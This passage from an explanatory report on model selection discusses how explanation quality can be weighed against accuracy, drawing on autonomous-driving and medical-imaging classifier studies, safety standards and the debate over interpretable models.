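27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the others. If the pairs are independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. However, there were only nine unsafe paths in all. The researchers also selected the scenes for variety, so the percentages don't apply to everyday driving.

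Yu and colleagues then had language models look for mismatches. The best version, which used Claude Opus 5.5 and information about the lanes, found 21 of the 26 mismatches with four false positives. It was less precise as a safety alarm, because it flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. In a moving car, such a check would have to finish within a tenth of a second, before the next plan. A developer comparing two models offline doesn't have this time limit and could count mismatches over thousands of simulated drives.

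None of these studies used its results to choose which model to deploy. Yu and colleagues studied a single model, so their finding doesn't show that a model with fewer mismatches is safer than one with more. A model could reach a perfect score by stating only vague reasons that fit any path.

Developers have so far used agreement mainly in training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model for a path close to the expert's, reasons that a separate critic rates as faithful, and the right format. These rewards are added with equal weight, so a better path can make up for less faithful reasons. *Commit2Drive* (2026) lists several other methods that encourage agreement through training data or rewards, and notes that hard guarantees mostly come from rule-based safeguards outside the model. As with heatmaps, a model trained for agreement needs to be tested with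 a measure that wasn't rewarded in training.

### Safety standards and the UN rules

Several industry standards shape how carmakers argue that a vehicle is safe. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though no part has failed, and an example would be a planner that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. In a safety case, an explanation score could support a narrow claim, for example that a detector relies on the pedestrians themselves and not on the crossings where they usually stand. The developer would also have to show that the score measures this. Testing the detector on images with the crossings removed would give more direct evidence.

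In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor its performance after launch. These requirements concern how the car drives, and neither WAM nor The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) mentions any duty to explain individual decisions. WAM expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times gives January 2027.

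The rules require every vehicle to store safety-relevant data, which could make explanations useful after a crash. If the recorder keeps the camera images and the manufacturer keeps the exact version of the model, investigators can run D-RISE on the frames before the impact, or erase an object and see whether the planned path changes. A stored sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" takes up far less space than images, but such sentences are only loosely tied to the path, so investigators should check the sentence against the images before they accept the reason it gives.

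## How much should explanation quality count beside accuracy?

None of the medical or driving rules described so far requires an explanation score, so a developer who measures one has to decide how much it should count. Classifiers A and B have the same test score, so even a tiny weight on the explanation score would settle the choice between them. Most candidates aren't exactly tied, so the developer usually needs a rule for combining the two scores.

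### Four rules

The weighted score that Jia and colleagues tried on tree photographs, with a weight of $\alpha$ on accuracy and $1-\alpha$ on the explanation score, sets an exchange rate between the two. For every extra point of explanation score, the rule accepts a loss of accuracy of up to

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\ \text{points}$$

This is one point at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.43 points at $\alpha = 0.7$. The rule assumes that a rise in the explanation score from 0.52 to 0.57 is worth as much as a rise from 0.82 to 0.87. It also assumes that a given score means the same thing for every candidate, which is doubtful when an explainer suits one model better than another.

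When explanation quality is used as a tie-breaker, the developer keeps every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best, then picks the one with the highest explanation score. This method uses only the order of the explanation scores, and only among models that are about equally accurate. Even if the scores are pure noise, the developer loses no more measured accuracy than the margin.

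The margin has to be measured from the most accurate model, because comparing models in pairs can leave no overall winner. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, and three models have accuracies of 80.0%, 79.3% and 78.6%, with the least accurate giving the best explanations and the most accurate giving the worst. The second model then beats the first on explanations, and the third beats the second. But the first beats the third on accuracy, because they are 1.4 points apart.

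A Pareto comparison drops a model if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. It needs no weight or margin, but it often leaves several models to choose from. It also treats every difference as real, so a model can stay in because of a 0.001 lead that another set of images would reverse.

A gate is a minimum requirement that a model must meet whatever its other scores. For an explanation score, this is the most demanding rule, because it assumes that a single value separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. A rank accuracy of 0.03 is twice the chance level on the collapsed-lung X-rays but a tenth of the chance level on the cats and dogs. A developer could instead require each model to beat its own chance level, which is easier to justify but excludes only models with very poor maps. Only a gate, among these rules, can reject every candidate.

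### The rules applied to bird photographs

Jia and colleagues published the accuracy and explanation scores of seven networks on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, which is enough to try all four rules. The explanation score is the pixelwise ROC AUC, with a box around the bird as the reference mask. These are test results, so they serve only as an illustration, and a developer would use validation images. Four of the networks matter for the choice:

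| Network | Accuracy | Guided Grad-CAM | Plain gradients | GradientSHAP | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 0.765 | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.632 | 0.661 |
| DenseNet | 0.764 | 0.649 | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.758 | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
| VGG-11 | 0.717 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.591 |

Inception-V3 ranks first on accuracy alone. When accuracy and explanation quality are weighted equally and the explanations come from Guided Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 ranks first with (0.758 + 0.681)/2 = 0.720, against 0.714 for Inception-V3. ResNet-50 also ranks first with plain gradients, but DenseNet ranks first with GradientSHAP and with Guided Backpropagation.

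The weight at which the choice switches between two models depends on how far each one leads. If Inception-V3 leads by $\Delta A$ in accuracy and ResNet-50 leads by $\Delta E$ in explanation score, they tie at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\Delta E}{\Delta E + \Delta A}$$

Here $\Delta A$ is 0.007. With Guided Grad-CAM, $\Delta E$ is 0.019, so ResNet-50 is ahead whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.73. With GradientSHAP, $\Delta E$ is only 0.005 and the switch comes at 0.42. A developer who had settled on $\alpha = 0.6$ would therefore rank these two networks differently depending on the explainer. (With GradientSHAP, DenseNet would beat them both at that weight.)

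All this depends on a small accuracy lead, about 40 of the roughly 5,800 test photographs. For a test set of that size, an accuracy near 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.006. Inception-V3's lead over DenseNet is about six photographs.

These are the choices under each rule, including all seven networks:

| Rule | Guided Grad-CAM | Plain gradients | GradientSHAP | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
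| Weighted score, $\alpha = 0.5$ | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | DenseNet |
| Tie-breaker, margin of 0.5 points | Inception-V3 | Inception-V3 | DenseNet | DenseNet |
| Tie-breaker, margin of 1 point | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | DenseNet |
| Tie-breaker, margin of 5 points | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 | DenseNet |
| Pareto comparison | Inception-V3, ResNet-50 | Inception-V3, ResNet-50 | Inception-V3, DenseNet, VGG-11 | Inception-V3, DenseNet |
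| Gate of 0.64, then accuracy | Inception-V3 | Inception-V3 | DenseNet | Inception-V3 |

The weighted score and the one-point tie-breaker select the same model whichever explainer is used, so here the choice of explainer matters more than the choice between these two rules. Widening the tie-breaker's margin to 5 points is risky. With GradientSHAP, the wider margin selects VGG-11, which is 4.8 points less accurate than Inception-V3, because VGG-11's explanation score is 0.009 higher than DenseNet's.

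The gate is just as sensitive to the chosen minimum score. With GradientSHAP, four networks pass at 0.64, only VGG-11 passes at 0.65, and none passes at 0.66. The Pareto comparison becomes less useful as the developer adds measures. With accuracy and all four explanation scores, it eliminates only AlexNet from the seven networks.

The weighted score also depends on how widely each measure's scores vary. The seven networks' GradientSHAP scores run from 0.622 to 0.650, and their Guided Grad-CAM scores from 0.508 to 0.681, so the same $\alpha$ gives Guided Grad-CAM about six times as much influence. A common remedy is to rescale each measure so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, but then the result depends on which models are compared. With rescaled GradientSHAP scores and equal weights, VGG-11 beats DenseNet by 0.91 to 0.84. If the developer leaves out AlexNet and SqueezeNet,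 the two least accurate networks, DenseNet beats VGG-11 by 0.74 to 0.60, even though neither of the removed networks could have won.

### Where the weight could come from

In their experiment on trees, Jia and colleagues also checked how closely the weighted score tracked test accuracy across the saved versions of each network. The correlation was highest when $\alpha$ was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the network. But the improvement over accuracy alone was small, ranging from 0.002 for ResNet-50 to 0.055 for AlexNet.

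*Leveraging explanation quality for model selection*, a tutorial for the explanation-scoring library teex, reports mixed results from a smaller version of the experiment on four breeds of cats and dogs. For a pretrained SqueezeNet, the correlation was 0.97 at $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 0.85 for accuracy alone. For a pretrained ResNet-18, accuracy alone was best, at 0.97, and explanations alone gave −0.33. The tutorial attributes the ResNet result to nearly perfect accuracy in every version of the model, which left little to predict.

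The tutorial's third network, a ResNet-18 with random starting weights, had a correlation of 0.35 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and −0.02 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Such jumps probably have little to do with the weight $\alpha$, because the published code trains new networks for every value, so each column of results describes different models. The code also freezes all layers but the last, which left this network near chance, with an accuracy of 26% on four classes in a preliminary run. The tutorial has no principled way to set $\alpha$ and suggests trying a range of values and taking the model that wins most often. This is less arbitrary than picking a single value, but the user must still choose the range.

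A better way would be to learn the weight from earlier models whose performance at other hospitals is known. The developer would fit

$$\text{external accuracy} \approx b_0 + b_A \cdot \text{test accuracy} + b_E \cdot \text{explanation score}$$

and use $\alpha = b_A/(b_A + b_E)$, provided neither coefficient is negative. If an extra point of test accuracy predicts 0.9 points of external accuracy, and an extra point of explanation score predicts 0.1, then $\alpha$ is 0.9. If explanations predict nothing once accuracy is known, $b_E$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 1. The answer holds only for the explainer and metric that produced the scores, and a reliable fit needs dozens of models. The experiments by Viviano and colleagues are the closest thing to such data, and they found no strong relationship between localization and generalization on medical images. For now, that argues for a high $\alpha$.

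### A comparison in which no model passed

In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) applied gates to six networks for driver monitoring, and none passed. The networks had to tell from a camera image whether an eye was open or closed. A drowsiness detector needs this information, but it isn't enough to diagnose drowsiness.

The networks are small, with 1.3 to 11.4 million weights. They were trained on near-infrared images of 26 people, and Florez-Zela tested them on 9,377 images of five others. Their macro-F1 scores were nearly tied, ranging from 0.957 to 0.979. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one. When he tested the same networks on RT-BENE, a collection of eye images from natural surroundings, their scores ranged from 0.207 to 0.777. Part of this drop may come from a change in the task, because RT-BENE labels blinks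 rather than closed eyes.

Before applying the gates, he trained new copies of the networks on RT-BENE and tested them on people who were not in their training data. This raised ShuffleNetV2's macro-F1 by 0.48 but lowered DeiT-Tiny's by 0.04, a change small enough to be chance. A network then had to meet three requirements:

- The version compiled for the car's computer had to give practically the same outputs as the original. All six passed.
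- On a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, it had to process both eyes within 33.3 milliseconds in 95% of runs, which allows 30 pairs of eyes per second.
- Under each of 21 distortions of the RT-BENE images, it had to recognize at least half of the blinks and half of the open eyes, without giving 95% or more of the images the same label.

| Network | Macro-F1, original test | Macro-F1, RT-BENE without retraining | Time for both eyes | Worst recall after retraining |
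|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.979 | 0.603 | 23.6 ms | 0.18 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.978 | 0.631 | 50.9 ms | 0.01 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | 0.777 | 52.7 ms | 0.31 |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.963 | 0.639 | 64.1 ms | 0.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.555 | 46.9 ms | 0.16 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 12.7 ms | 0.00 |

All six models failed the recall requirement, and only MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 were fast enough. The recall requirement is stricter than it may look. Although guessing by coin toss would get about half of each class right, the requirement applies to the worst of the 21 distortions, 15 of which are random noise in three strengths.

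Under strong noise, DeiT-Tiny missed 69% of the blinks, while MobileNetV3-Large mistook 82% of the open eyes for blinks. On a computer twice as fast, all six networks would meet the deadline but still fail on recall.

Florez-Zela set the requirements in advance and did not relax them when no network passed. He describes them as thresholds for comparing models, not as limits for certifying a car. The results come from one training seed, and the timing leaves out steps such as finding the eyes in the picture. Another seed could change individual figures, but the finding that no network passed is believable because most networks are far below the recall requirement.

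An older weighted score, which combined accuracy, explainability, efficiency and robustness for four of the six networks, would have favored ShuffleNetV2. Florez-Zela tried all 176,851 ways to divide the weight among the four measures in steps of one percentage point, and ShuffleNetV2 came first in 74.6% of them. It also came first in a safety profile that gave 30% each to accuracy and robustness and 20% each to explainability and efficiency. Yet ShuffleNetV2 gave nearly every image the same label under ten of the distortions, and it had the worst deletion score of the six networks.

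The older weighted score used earlier measurements of explainability and robustness. A new one that included the 21 distortions might have ranked ShuffleNetV2 lower, but it would still have put some network first without showing that none was good enough.

### Why the study kept explanations out of the gates

Florez-Zela used RISE to explain six networks' predictions on 500 images that all six had classified correctly. Each network's score was the area under the deletion curve divided by the starting probability, with lower scores being better. Scores ranged from 0.583 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.911 for ShuffleNetV2.

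The insertion score was harder to use. It starts from a blurred image, and its normalized form divides by the difference between the network's probabilities for the original and the blurred version:

$$I^{\text{norm}} = \int_0^1 \frac{i(u) - f_b}{f_0 - f_b}\,du$$

Here $f_0$ is the probability for the original image, $f_b$ for the blurred one, and $i(u)$ for the blurred image after restoring a fraction $u$ of the pixels. If $f_0$ and $f_b$ are almost equal, the result is meaningless, so Florez-Zela required a difference of at least 0.05. Between 17.6% and 88.6% of the images met this condition, depending on the network. Only 49 met it for all six networks, and 31 of those showed the same person.

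The same difficulty probably affects the deletion scores. If a network gives the blurred image about the same probability as the original, the deletion curve starts and ends at about the same height, and its area can be close to 1 even if the map is good. This can easily happen with two classes, because the network has to classify even an unrecognizable eye as open or closed. ShuffleNetV2's poor deletion score may therefore reflect its response to blurred images as much as the quality of its maps.

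The five test participants were also too few to establish a difference between any two networks. The significance test calculates how often a result at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each person's difference were random. Five signs can form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, and the two most extreme are all positive and all negative. Even if one network did better for all five people, the p-value would therefore be at least 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

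For these reasons, Florez-Zela reported faithfulness only as diagnostic evidence. That seems right here, because using the insertion score as a gate would have meant judging one network on 88 images and another on 443.

### Computing cost

RISE alone took about 12.3 million model runs in this study (500 images × 6 models × 4,096 masks). The deletion and insertion curves and a check with new random masks brought the total to about 15.3 million. The cost of comparing six models on 500 images depends heavily on the method:

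| Method | Computations |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3,000 gradient computations |
| Edited images (one prediction before the edit and one after) | 6,000 predictions |
| Integrated Gradients with 50 steps | 150,000 gradient computations |
| RISE with 4,096 masks | 12.3 million predictions |

Even RISE is practical for small networks on a modern graphics processor. At 1,000 predictions per second, 12.3 million predictions take about three and a half hours. A commercial product that takes one second per prediction would need 142 days to make them, but less than two hours to process the edited images.

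The amount of computation rises quickly if a developer uses explanations to choose between saved versions of a model. In the tree experiment, Jia and colleagues needed about 2,650 Guided Grad-CAM maps for one network in one run. RISE with 4,096 masks would need about 10.9 million predictions to produce the same number of maps.

A developer who uses gates can avoid most of this computation by first checking the requirements that take the least computation to test. In the driver-monitoring study, RISE would have needed only 4.1 million predictions if it had been run just on the two networks that were fast enough, and none if it had been run after the recall test. The developer might still want maps for the rejected networks to find out why they failed, but these maps wouldn't have to cover 500 images.

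### Models that are interpretable by design

All four rules assume that the developer will explain a finished model with a separate method. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should instead build interpretable models, whose explanation is their own computation. Rudin reasons that a perfect explanation of a black box would make the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. She also describes the problem seen with the fox photographs, where the maps didn't show what the classifier had detected. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

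Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She argues partly that a large Rashomon set, the set of models with similarly good accuracy, is likely to include one that people can understand. This doesn't guarantee that such a model exists, and she acknowledges that finding one can be computationally hard. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. A model with three simple rules predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors.

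For images, her example is the prototype network. During training, it finds parts of images that are typical of each class, such as the head of a certain sparrow. It then compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each class. She says that in 2018 these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks researchers had built them from.

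Later evidence on the accuracy of interpretable models is mixed but has become more favourable. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) still describes matching the accuracy of black boxes with truly interpretable models as an unsolved problem. *OPAL* (2026) reports that its prototype method matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 experiments, with an average gain of 2.94 percentage points. The experiments covered nine convolutional networks and five image collections whose classes look alike. This is good evidence that interpretability needn't reduce accuracy on such tasks, but it comes from the method's developers and doesn't cover medical images or driving. The patch-based chest X-ray network described in the seventh section, which nearly tied with an ordinary one, is closer to the hospital's task.

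It is more doubtful whether people can understand these models. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), a prototype network classified bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing the birds with parts of cars. Prototype networks compare images using features that an ordinary, uninterpretable network has learned, so they can score two parts as similar when a person would see no resemblance. When the prototype is a bird's head, users may accept the explanation because it looks sensible. The prediction does depend on the prototypes, as Rudin requires, but the prototypes don't show which features the network matched. Interpretable models therefore still need the same tests for shortcuts as black boxes, as the B-cos networks' reliance on backgrounds also showed.

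Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would break ties by the model's design instead of an explanation score. Nobody would have to choose an explainer or a metric, but someone would have to decide which designs count as interpretable and how close "equally well" has to be. She also considers a weaker rule that would make companies report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which a hospital could already ask vendors to do.

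### Validation or explicit assessment?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) instead conclude from the weaknesses of explanations that developers should validate models rigorously, on internal and external data, rather than rely on explanations to create trust. For model selection, this means setting $\alpha$ to 1 and spending the effort on better accuracy data. However, their main concern is decisions about individual patients, so their argument does not rule out using explanations to find faults during development.

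*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* supports them, along with studies of how a model affects medical decisions. It warns that clinicians may read an explanation as a statement about causes and wrongly dismiss a model whose explanation conflicts with what they know. Scoring explanations against expert masks could likewise lead evaluators to wrongly reject a model that uses sound evidence outside the masks.

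*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) replies that validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of AI systems, and calls explainable AI the main tool against this danger. This argument is strongest for shortcuts that also work at the new hospital, because external results can't reveal them. But saliency maps often failed to reveal planted shortcuts, and a suspected shortcut can be tested with edited images, without an explainer.

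A practical objection to relying on external validation is that researchers rarely do it. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals test their models on external data. A hospital may therefore have to choose between models with no external results. The best remedy would then be to test the models on its own labelled X-rays, and the experts who draw masks for a localization score could label many more X-rays in the same time. If a yes-or-no label takes one minute instead of the five assumed earlier for a mask, two radiologists could label 980 X-rays in the time they need to outline a finding on 196.

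Cedro and Chlebus take a position between these, recommending that explanations be assessed explicitly alongside accuracy. But they propose no weight or threshold, and their results don't show how much the assessment should count. The driver-monitoring study assessed explanations but gave them no weight in choosing a model. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that unstable explanations with limited fidelity can add uncertainty instead of removing it. The bird photographs illustrate that risk, because the preferred network changes with the explainer. The candidates' accuracies are also so close that a few hundred more labelled photographs wouldn't separate them.
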